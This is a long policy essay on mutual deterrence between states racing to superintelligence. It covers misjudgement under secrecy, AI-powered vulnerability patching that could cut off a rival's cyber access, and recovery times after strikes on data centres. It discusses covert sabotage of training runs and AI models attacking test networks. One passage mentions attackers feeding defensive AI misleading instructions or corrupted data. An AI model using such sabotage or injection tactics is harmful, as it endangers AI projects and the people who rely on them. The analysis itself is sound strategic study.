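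Secrecy can make either error more likely. A government that sees only public data may underestimate a rival's progress and miss a dangerous project, or it may know that it lacks the most important evidence, assume the worst and strike a harmless one. The leader can also misjudge the rival. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects an attack as soon as the other thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. Such an attack would be preemptive, and it could happen even if neither side were close to a breakthrough.

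### Would a faster race be safer?

If uncertainty makes governments attack, getting through the uncertain period sooner might reduce the danger. Sarah Kreps, co-author of the statistical studies of attacks on nuclear programmes, argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that the danger comes less from AGI itself than from a long period in which states know it is coming but cannot judge how far their rivals have got. In her view, faster and more open development would shorten that period. Once AGI existed, it could also help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

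The length of the period matters. If misjudgement had a 1% chance of starting a war each month, the total risk would be 91% over twenty years but only 21% over two. A faster race would be no safer if the monthly risk rose about tenfold, since a 10% monthly risk over two years gives a total risk of 92%.

But the risk is unlikely to be the same every month. A government has little reason to bomb a project it expects to take another twenty years, and much more reason to bomb one it thinks may succeed next spring. Speeding up development would mostly remove the early, safer years and leave governments less time to investigate alarms in the later, more dangerous ones. In the timing example, a faster race also made the government strike earlier, while it still thought the project was probably harmless.

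Kreps cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as evidence that uncertainty is dangerous. But all of them came after the United States had built the atomic bomb, so they do not show that the period before a breakthrough is the most dangerous. They suggest that uncertainty can continue after a breakthrough, as one would expect from Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies.

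Her argument also depends on two assumptions that now look doubtful. She expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks it could arrive before 2028. She also assumed that AI development would be open enough for governments to follow benchmark results and the scale of training. They can do so for released models, but Anthropic's redactions and unreleased models conceal much of what matters most. Development has sped up without becoming correspondingly more open. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and so much rapid change makes international crises likely. He has the better case on present evidence, though Kreps may be right that a fast race with real transparency would be safer than a slow, secret one.

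### Recognising the last chance

A government could prepare for its last chance to strike only if it knew what would end that chance. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz lists several dates that people confuse when they discuss AI timelines, including when a system with certain abilities exists, when AI takes over AI research, when AI affects the physical world, and when human decisions no longer change the outcome (the point of futility). The point of futility might come before all the others or after some of them.

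Even people inside a project may recognise such a date only afterwards. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the automation of its own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. In the bottom row of the recursion table, the last three years' worth of progress takes less time than that, under three months.

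A foreign government would be slower still, unless it had decided beforehand what evidence would be enough. It could choose a visible sign, such as a sudden halt to a company's public releases or a large shift of chips from customers to research, but both have innocent explanations. Better proof would require the kind of access METR had, and even with the company's help and eleven weeks on site, METR could not say whether research had sped up by a third or threefold.

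## Cyber evidence: could a rival's AI close off sabotage

METR studied Anthropic's research by invitation, but a rival government would have to break in, and the access it used to watch a project would often let it sabotage the project too. Such access depends heavily on software flaws that the owner has not noticed, and AI models have become very good at finding them. A leading project could therefore use its own AI to shut a rival out, perhaps without knowing that the rival had been inside.

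### How a rival could lose its access

The worry can be set out in four steps:

1. An AI project trains a model that finds software flaws better than any earlier one, and uses it on the project's own systems before outsiders can get hold of it.
2. The model finds the flaws that the rival relies on, along with many that nobody has exploited, and the project repairs them all.
3. The rival sees its ways in disappear, or expects them to, and cannot tell how long the rest will last.
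4. It must use its remaining access soon or be left with a choice between physical attack and doing nothing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a version of this argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They oppose racing and think deterrence deserves study, but they warn that a well-funded project might have enough AI systems fixing bugs to resist even a state's highest-priority cyber operation. Better surveillance could also make insider sabotage harder. A deterrence regime like MAIM would then depend solely on the threat of missile attacks, which they consider dangerously unstable. In their example, a state wrongly believes, perhaps because its opponent has begun to hide its work, that the opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, and considers firing missiles at the building.

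The danger could arise even without a perfect defence, if just one frightened state had lost its cyber options, or if hackers could still get in but could no longer do enough damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that severe, targeted damage is already hard to do, because few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving the states with the best hackers.

A state also uses up its access by attacking. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, asks whether repeated sabotage is possible, since working methods might run out as attackers use them and targets strengthen their defences. Stuxnet, for instance, revealed weaknesses that Iran could then correct.

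Whether the rival runs out of access depends on how fast it finds new ways in. Suppose it finds one every two months, and the project closes 10% of the open ones each month. The rival will then have five on average (0.5 divided by 0.1). If AI raises the share the project closes to 40%, the average falls to 1.25, and if discoveries come at random, the rival will have none 29% of the time. But if AI also lets the rival find two each month, the average returns to five.

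Even an evenly matched contest between AI attackers and AI defenders would make the most covert kind of sabotage harder. Each way in would last two and a half months on average instead of ten, and its chance of surviving for six months would fall from 53% to 5%. That matters little for an attack that takes a day, but a great deal for an operation that has to corrupt a training run slowly enough to pass for bad luck.

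### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI's ability to find software flaws is no longer in serious doubt. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from the public because Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Within about a month, Anthropic and these organisations had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used it to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and it flagged 23,019 suspected flaws. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those the model rated as serious. They found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

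Public disclosures rose accordingly. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the total for all software passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the figure for the whole of 2025.

Repairs have been much slower. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, who had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In November the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 37,966 findings of all severities. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had made 7,349 of these public and marked only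 217 as fixed. In the previous two months it had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more repairs.

VulnCheck calls this a staggering failure, which is too harsh. Maintainers can seldom repair a flaw before they learn of it, although other people sometimes find the same flaw independently, and the ledger marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. It is therefore fairer to compare the 217 repairs with the public findings, of which they make up 3%. The ledger probably misses some repairs, since VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, but 3% is still very low. VulnCheck also has evidence that some findings are worthless. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer automated scanner and rated another six as minor.

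Organisations repair flaws much faster when they own the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of a security product that uses a weaker Anthropic model repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to their fixing their own software. An AI project likewise controls its training code, its internal tools and most of its settings. It can order its engineers to make a change the same day, and it has more computing power to search for flaws than almost anyone else. The backlog in open-source software is therefore a poor guide to how quickly such a project could repair its own software, although it does affect the open-source components the project uses.

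Ordinary firms are slower because they must wait for suppliers, then test and install what arrives. Many take weeks or months, according to *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026). Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help. Hendrix and Faler list outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, which suggest that hurried repairs were breaking things. An AI project that rewrote its systems in a hurry could interrupt its own training, giving a rival the delay it wanted without any sabotage. The rival would also find it easier to pass off real sabotage as another failed repair.

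### What the same models do for an attacker

The British government's AI Security Institute tests how well models attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. A month later, the institute reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in six of ten attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

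The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route planted for an attacker to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models in its title broke into the range without human help in every completed run, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 12 times. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped design the harder ranges, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

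The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the simulated network and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that stop the public version from helping hackers, but this hardly matters, since a state would use a model without them. The result applies most directly to ordinary firms, many of which have reasonable controls but nobody monitoring their networks at night. It is weaker evidence about a leading AI project, which can afford a security team and use its own models to look for intruders around the clock.

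Attackers seem to have gained little so far, judging by known attacks on reported flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that criminals and spies had exploited only 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered, and VulnCheck found that they had exploited two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. An intelligence agency that was saving a flaw for use against a rival's AI project would keep it secret, so neither figure would include it.

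A project's advantage in defending itself depends partly on how long it has the best model to itself. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In December the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that this gap had broadly held. On three of the new cyber ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, although neither completed the hardest range. CSIS's mid-2026 study *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expected China to have Mythos-like capabilities within slightly less than a year, if it did not already have them.

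A lead of a few months may be enough for a defender. A project that searches its code with a new model will probably find most of the flaws a rival's older model could find, and can fix them before the rival catches up. But this advantage applies only to code the project has searched, and AI systems now write new code very quickly. CSIS cites expert warnings that AI introduces new flaws in over 10% of its coding work. So the project has to keep searching, and a rival that catches up even briefly may find a flaw the project has missed.

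### Securing a whole organisation

Finding and repairing flaws is not enough to make an organisation safe, because attackers can also get in through its people, its suppliers and equipment that is hard to update. The closest public example of an organisation similar to an AI project defending itself with AI is an exercise at the AI Security Institute. In July, the institute reported that its staff had spent two weeks using several leading models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of its cloud research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This was very quick, but the exercise covered only one platform and one kind of weakness, and the repairs do not show how many problems are left.

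CSIS reached a similar view of the wider field. AI has sped up monitoring and some kinds of repair, but the strongest results come from pilots and controlled settings. CSIS expects a transition period of severe vulnerability, in which attackers may move faster than defenders who still rely on older procedures. Small companies and local utilities will probably lag because they lack money, expertise and a sense of urgency, and their industrial control systems are often so old that they need custom repairs.

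An AI project can avoid some of these problems, but not all, by spending money. It may buy electricity from a utility it does not control, and chips, cooling equipment and software from companies with weaker security than its own. CSIS also repeats a report that Mythos was able to breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. If that is right, even the US government, with its enormous resources and obvious motive to secure its networks, had not done so by the spring of 2026.

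A table in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the original MAIM paper, classes patching known flaws as a "tame" problem, with clear criteria for success, and insider threats as a "wicked" one with no lasting solution. An employee whom a foreign state has bribed or blackmailed may be authorised to use the system. AI monitoring might notice unusual behaviour, but researchers' legitimate work is often unusual too. Attackers can also target the defensive AI. CSIS describes them feeding such systems misleading instructions or corrupted data, in some cases to turn a defence against its owner.

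These weaknesses allow different kinds of sabotage. An attacker needs long access to the training systems to degrade a model unnoticed, and the project controls those systems most closely and can search them most thoroughly. Causing a power failure may take only brief access to a poorly defended supplier, but the attack will be obvious, and the project can resume from a saved copy once the power returns. Self-repair is therefore likely to close off subtle sabotage by remote hackers first. A rival could still use insiders or disruptive attacks, but both carry more risk for the attacker.

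On the evidence up to December 2026, a leading project could probably make its own software much harder to break into within weeks or months, but nobody has shown that it could keep out a determined state altogether. A rival would be wrong to assume it has already lost every option short of missiles, but would have good reason to doubt that its current access will still work next year.

### An agreement not to fortify

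Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to remain able to sabotage one another's AI projects, so they propose "formal understandings" that states will not fortify their AI data centres. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. During the Cold War, each superpower relied on being able to destroy the other in retaliation. A defence that could stop most missiles would have weakened that threat, and might have tempted its owner to strike first and then shoot down the few missiles that survived. The two governments therefore agreed to limit such defences. The MAIM paper describes fortification as impractical, but warns that even rumours of it could alarm a rival.

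The analogy with missile defences fits fortified buildings better than software. Satellites can photograph the large radars and launchers that missile defences need, and bunkers are also hard to hide, but there is nothing to photograph when a project repairs a software flaw. An agreement limited to fortified buildings would leave a project free to repair its own software, while one that covered software would require states to leave known flaws open to any hacker. The MAIM paper instead recommends that developers patch known flaws so that terrorists cannot steal model weights.

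It argues that states should respond to better cyber defence by expanding their means of disrupting AI projects by computer, so that they never have to resort to missiles. But if both sides follow this advice, they will compete to find ways into each other's projects and close the ways into their own, which is the contest in the calculation above. That contest may stay balanced for a long time, though each side would have to keep renewing its access and could never be sure that it had enough.

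In RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller instead propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. They believe that states could enter an all-out race if they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops, and to leave decision-makers as many options as possible afterwards.

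They also draw on the Cold War, but on the developments that stabilised it. Strategists at the time generally thought it dangerous to shield cities from missiles and reassuring to protect the missiles themselves, in silos and submarines. If neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, neither had a reason to try. An AI project could resemble either the city or the submarine. If the finished system would let its owner dominate everyone, protecting the project removes the rival's last means of restraining the owner, as shielding a city would have done. If it would only make the owner stronger, protecting it removes the temptation to strike early. The two proposals thus rest on different beliefs about what AGI would do, and evidence about cyber defence cannot settle which belief is right.

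Unlike secrecy and strong barriers to intrusion, resilience can protect a project from sabotage without stopping a rival from watching. A project that keeps clean copies of its work and can tell when someone has tampered with a model loses little even if intruders get in. A rival that can see the project but cannot stop it is still in a weak position, but it is less likely to attack because of a false alarm than one that cannot see it.

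### Security that stops criminals but not states

Barnett and Scher note that a regime based on threats of sabotage needs an intermediate level of security, strong enough to keep model weights from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for states to observe and disrupt one another's projects. They would prefer an international halt and are unsure that such a regime would be stable. Delaney similarly advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence not to pursue level 5 security, the highest level on a scale, meant to protect against the most capable states. Without it, rivals could see more and cyberattacks would be more effective, so states would have less need for missiles. He says anyone who prefers the race should instead harden data centres in advance and promise severe retaliation.

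Until recently, the middle position looked feasible because states had far better hackers than criminals. AI is narrowing that gap. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills by about the middle of 2027. A gang with a few hundred dollars could then exploit a flaw that a project had left open for the Chinese or US government. The project could hide the flaw and tell only the rival government, but it would have to trust that government to keep the secret and not to steal the weights.

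States still have advantages that a downloaded model does not provide. They can recruit employees, pressure suppliers, intercept equipment and wait for years. A project that repaired all its software might therefore shut out most criminals and still be vulnerable to a patient intelligence service. Something like the middle position could come about this way without anyone choosing it. But no government could adjust it precisely, and better staff monitoring would gradually erode it.

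An agreed arrangement would be more dependable than a hidden weakness. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention joint off-switches, which would let states halt projects together, and AI inspectors, which would report whether a site was obeying agreed limits without revealing its secrets. With these, a rival could still monitor the work or stop it even as the project repaired every flaw it could find. Neither exists yet in a form that two suspicious governments would trust.

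### Whether losing access brings a strike forward

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that a state without cyber options would turn to missiles. It could also give up, or sabotage the project early. An example with invented numbers helps show when each is likely. A government is 50% confident that a rival's project is dangerous, and values stopping a dangerous project at 100. Covert sabotage has a 60% chance of working and a downside of 5 on the same scale. A missile strike has an 80% chance of working and a downside of 30, or 90 if nuclear retaliation is a real possibility. The government can make only one attempt. If it waits six months and keeps its access, it will learn for certain whether the project is dangerous.

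| | Missile strike costs 30 | Missile strike costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage now | 25 | 25 |
| Wait, with access secure | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Wait, with a 50% chance of losing access but not the evidence | 26.3 | 13.8 |
| Wait, with a 50% chance of losing access and the evidence | 18.8 | 13.8 |

When its access is secure, the government waits for proof and leaves a harmless project alone. When it may lose access, a government that will not risk a missile strike sabotages the project immediately, even at even odds that the project is dangerous, because it would have no other way to stop it later. A government willing to accept the consequences of a missile strike can still wait, but only if it will keep receiving evidence from another source.

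In practice, hackers who lose access to a project can usually no longer observe it either. The bottom row shows that both governments should act immediately in that case. If the government that would lose less by a missile strike waits anyway and is shut out, it will still be only 50% confident, and a missile strike will be worth 10 to it. It would attack, and half the time its target would be a harmless project. This is close to the situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. It arises because the government has lost its mildest weapon and its best source of evidence at the same time.

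The right-hand column better describes the United States and China, given how each could retaliate. Between them, a project that repairs itself is more likely to provoke hurried cyber sabotage than a missile strike, and once the cyber access is gone, there would most likely be no response. That would change if a government came to see its rival's breakthrough as a threat to its own survival. If it valued stopping a dangerous project at 300 instead of 100, even a missile strike at a cost of 90 would seem worthwhile at 50% confidence (0.5 × 0.8 × 300 − 90 = 30).

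The rival may get no warning of this. A bunker like Iran's plant at Fordow takes years to build, which gives other governments time to argue about it, but a project could repair much of its software in a few weeks, just to keep criminals out. To avoid alarming its rival, a leader could offer inspections or regular briefings before starting the repairs, to replace the intelligence the rival would lose. Otherwise, the rival's first sign of the repairs may be a sudden loss of intelligence on the project, which it would also expect just before a breakthrough.

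## Physical evidence: what destroying data centres would achieve, and when it would be too late

The missile strike in the last example had an 80% chance of working, but the example left out how long the project would stay stopped. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in 2026 give some idea of how strikes damage a data centre and how slowly it recovers. They are less useful for estimating how far an attack would set back an AI project, because a project that loses a data centre can continue elsewhere if it can get chips.

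### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates. A third drone came down near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres separate enough that one zone can keep running when another fails. The strikes took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline, Tom's Hardware reported in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

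More attacks followed. On 23 March Amazon said that drones had disrupted its Bahrain cloud region (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). In early April Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed an Amazon site there, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility (UNN, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*). In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Neither Amazon nor the two governments concerned had responded when Kamiar (2026) reported the claim in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*.

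In September Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates (AFP's *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026)). The damage in Bahrain extended over several availability zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Separate zones protect well against a fire or a power cut, but an enemy can hit all of them in the same war. An AI project that wanted its work to survive would therefore need to keep copies outside the attacker's reach.

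Iran gave more than one reason for the attacks. Its Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site in March for its possible role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American military does use Amazon's cloud, partly to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but a week after the strikes it was still unknown whether they had interrupted any of this, as Kahn reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The Guards described the April attack as retaliation for assassinations and called it their "first action" against American and Israeli "espionage" firms (Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026)). Calling it the first is hard to reconcile with the claim that the March strike was deliberate.

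Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, thinks the strikes were also meant to create hesitation about the Emirates' plans for AI infrastructure, and that they failed to do so. State-backed firms kept building a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi (The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). But OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the campus, had still not signed a lease by September, and the Emirates were considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The lease may have stalled for other reasons. If the Emirates do build underground, the strikes will have encouraged the kind of hardening that Iran turned to.

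### Why this is weak evidence about an AI project

Even on Soliman's reading, Iran was not trying to stop a model in training. The sites mostly served ordinary cloud customers, and Amazon had opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its Emirates region in 2022. The March strikes hit three of the Gulf's 233 operating data centres, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Some of its sites were out of action for more than six months, but the company lost very little of its total capacity.

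The length of the outage is also a poor guide to how long strikes would delay a rival AI project. Some of the damage that Amazon reported in September may date from April or July, and a company has little reason to rebuild quickly within range of the next attack. A government racing towards AGI on its own territory would probably rebuild faster, but it might also face a much heavier attack. Iran damaged three buildings with a few drones, whereas a major power that believed its survival was at stake could use missiles against every large site it had found.

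The strikes are better evidence of how exposed these buildings are. Data centres rely on cooling and power equipment that often stands outside, so an attacker can shut them down without reaching the computers. Their fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders on the ground. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that new sites in the Gulf might need missile defences. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that air defences, jamming and reinforced construction are expensive and may fail against a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

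### How long a project would take to recover

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a project's computing capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, as the world's capacity to run AI agents recently did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This is a continuous growth rate of g = ln 4.6, or about 1.53 a year. Suppose an attacker then destroys a share f of the project's chips.

If new chips keep arriving as before, deliveries over the next t years add e^(gt) − 1 times the original stock. The project still has 1 − f of that stock, so it is back where it was when

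(1 − f) + (e^(gt) − 1) = 1, which gives t = ln(1 + f)/g.

A project that loses half its chips recovers in about three months, and one that loses 90% in about five.

Rebuilding may instead depend on what survives, for example if a company pays for new chips with the money its existing chips earn. The surviving stock then has to grow back at the old rate:

(1 − f) × e^(gt) = 1, which gives t = ln(1/(1 − f))/g.

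Recovery now takes about five months after losing half the chips and 18 months after losing 90%.

These figures give the delay for a project that had just enough chips for its breakthrough when the strike came. A project still short of chips loses less time if deliveries continue, because later deliveries are so large that the destroyed chips soon matter little. The table gives the delay in months.

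| When the project would have had enough chips | Half destroyed, deliveries continue | 90% destroyed, deliveries continue | Half destroyed, regrowth from survivors | 90% destroyed, regrowth from survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the strike | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 18 |
| Six months later | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 18 |
| A year later | 0.8 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 18 |

If chip deliveries continue, an attack causes the longest delay when it comes just before the project has enough chips for the breakthrough. Striking a year early, to be safe, delays the project by only a few weeks. This gives the attacker a reason to wait, despite the pressure to strike before the rival hardens its sites. But to time the attack well, the attacker must know how many chips the breakthrough needs, and even the project's own engineers may not know that.

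The delays may also be shorter than an attacker wants. In an earlier example, the rival was three months from a breakthrough and the attacker was ten months away, so the attacker needed to delay the rival by more than seven months to finish first. Only the last column shows delays that long. Delaney counted sabotage as successful if it delayed American AI development by at least six months. By the first formula, destroying all of a project's chips would delay it by less than that, 5.5 months.

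Slower growth lengthens all these delays. The figure of 4.6 is the growth in how much work the world's chips can do when they run AI agents. By a simpler measure of computing power, the same stock grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, every recovery time in the top row is about 60% longer, and destroying 61% of the chips is enough for a six-month delay even if deliveries continue. A single project may also grow faster or slower than the world total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

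### Why chips matter more than buildings

The two formulas give very different results because they differ in the supply of new chips. A rich developer whose suppliers are unharmed is close to the first case, and could recover even faster by taking deliveries meant for others. Epoch AI estimates that one large site Anthropic uses, at New Carlisle, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit) and cost about $35 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, the American firm Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s. If the US government could redirect all of them to one project, that project could replace New Carlisle's computing power in about a month.

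A government could also requisition chips that are already running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, of which New Carlisle held less than 5%. The leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. In late 2025, about 71% of that computing belonged to five companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Washington could negotiate with them much faster than it could build a new site, but their customers would lose services and the machines might not be well suited to training a single large model.

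Interrupting deliveries can delay a project more than destroying its chips. The project in the bottom row of the table, which needs another year of deliveries, would lose 0.8 months if half its chips were destroyed, but three months if its suppliers stopped delivering for three months and all later deliveries arrived three months late.

Several stages of the supply chain have few alternatives. Epoch AI found that production in 2025 was limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and by the fast memory itself. Brookings points out that advanced chip manufacturing is concentrated in Taiwan. Disrupting that manufacturing would greatly slow American developers, but it would also hurt much of the world economy, probably including the attacker's. In the Intelligence Rising games, seizing Taiwan's factories slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

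The two formulas may not apply to a country that cannot buy advanced chips. Russia does not receive large, growing deliveries of chips that could make up for the supercomputers Yandex lost. China is in a stronger position, but export controls would still make it harder for a Chinese developer than for an American one to replace its chips. The same strike would therefore probably delay a Chinese project longer than an American one, which makes striking a more useful option for the United States than for China and gives China more reason to fear a strike.

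Destroying the buildings matters most when the project has nowhere else to put new chips. Both formulas assume that it has spare halls with power and cooling, or can get them in time. But Brookings notes that a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States. A developer that lost its largest site and had no other source of power might get new chips within months but be unable to switch them on. The table would then understate the delay, possibly by a lot.

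### Whether a delay is worth having

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, is the best-known case against relying on sabotage. It lists seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and finds that MAIM lacks or may lack most of them. One is the near certainty that a retaliatory strike would do terrible damage. The owner of a destroyed data centre can rebuild it, move the training to another one, spread it over many, or put it underground, so a state cannot be sure that sabotage would work and cannot threaten it convincingly.

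They add that the attacker would have to fear retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be a graver step. They also think that China could very likely steal an American model, at least given the security in place when they wrote, and so stay competitive without an attack.

Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in MIRI's critique of MAIM, but focuses more on how much a delay matters to the state that suffers it. He separates deterrence by denial, where the threat is that the project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, where the threat is harm beyond the project. He thinks sabotage can only slow a project down, because an attacker will rarely reach enough of its hardware, which may be of different types and belong to different organisations. A government that hopes to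 dominate the world will put up with a delay, so a rival would have to threaten its other interests as well to deter it, which makes a wider war more likely. He does allow that a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter cautious leaders.

Defenders of MAIM reply that AI projects are still easy to cripple because they need a lot of computing concentrated in a few places. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article makes this argument and adds that stealing a model is another way to disable a rival's bid, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Hendrycks and colleagues also stress that most AI computing sits in large data centres and that the chips come from complex, centralised supply chains.

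The trend so far supports the defenders' view on concentration. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is equivalent to 3.3-fold growth per year, compared with 2.6-fold for the world's total computing power, so the largest site's share has probably been rising. Developers were still building ever larger single sites in 2026, though dispersed training may become common.

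The two sides are partly answering different questions. Abecassis is right that a few months' delay would seldom deter a government that expected to dominate the world. But an attacker may still want the time for its own purposes, and stealing the rival's model first can make the delay more useful. If the attacker then destroys most of the rival's chips, both sides have the same model, but the attacker can run far more copies.

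Repeated attacks could prolong the delay, but the attacker would have to strike more and more often. If deliveries continue and the attacker destroys 90% of the project's chips each time the stock returns to its original size, the project recovers from the first strike in five months. By then its deliveries are larger, so it recovers from the second strike in three months and from the third in little more than two. Against a nuclear power, such a campaign would be hard to distinguish from a war. An attacker that could not also cut off the supply of chips would do better to decide beforehand what it wanted to achieve in the first few months of delay.

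### What could make a strike futile

A strike on data centres can limit what the owner does with a model even if copies of the weights are safe elsewhere. Such copies are the most familiar reason for thinking that a strike would come too late. Suppose a finished model does the work of 10,000 researchers on the project's chips. If a strike destroyed 90% of the chips, the model would do the work of 1,000. That would greatly slow an intelligence recursion, but 1,000 might be enough to design a particular weapon. Copies therefore make a strike futile only if the attacker fears something the model can do with few chips.

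An outsider would struggle to find out about the copies. Satellite photographs cannot show a file being moved, and a spy who finds one copy cannot rule out others. Since copying is easy and the recent experience of Amazon's customers has publicly shown its value, an attacker should assume that safe copies exist from early in the training.

Dispersed computing makes a strike less valuable because one attack destroys a smaller share of the chips. If a project spreads its chips evenly over ten sites and the attacker destroys three, the project can replace the lost chips in about two months if deliveries continue. The attacker would have to destroy nine sites to cause the five-month delay in the table. Dispersal makes an attack futile once there are more sites than the attacker can reach at one time, or once the surviving sites have enough chips to finish the project's work. Brookings describes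 large data centres as costly to conceal, so a government could probably count them. Learning which ones were working together would be much harder, particularly if the project rented space in buildings that also served ordinary customers.

Know-how also survives an attack on the machines, and it can reduce the number of chips the project needs. If better methods let the project run on half the chips it owns, destroying half of them would not delay it. An attack can therefore become futile sooner, without any visible change at the sites. An attacker could learn of this only from a source inside the project or by inferring it from the quality of the models the company released.

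Once a project's methods are published, destroying it does not stop other companies or countries from using them, so a strike can no longer prevent the breakthrough and can only determine who makes it first. The attacker can also use the published methods, so it may be able to catch up without an attack and would then have less reason to strike. Publication is the easiest to verify of all the conditions that could make a strike futile.

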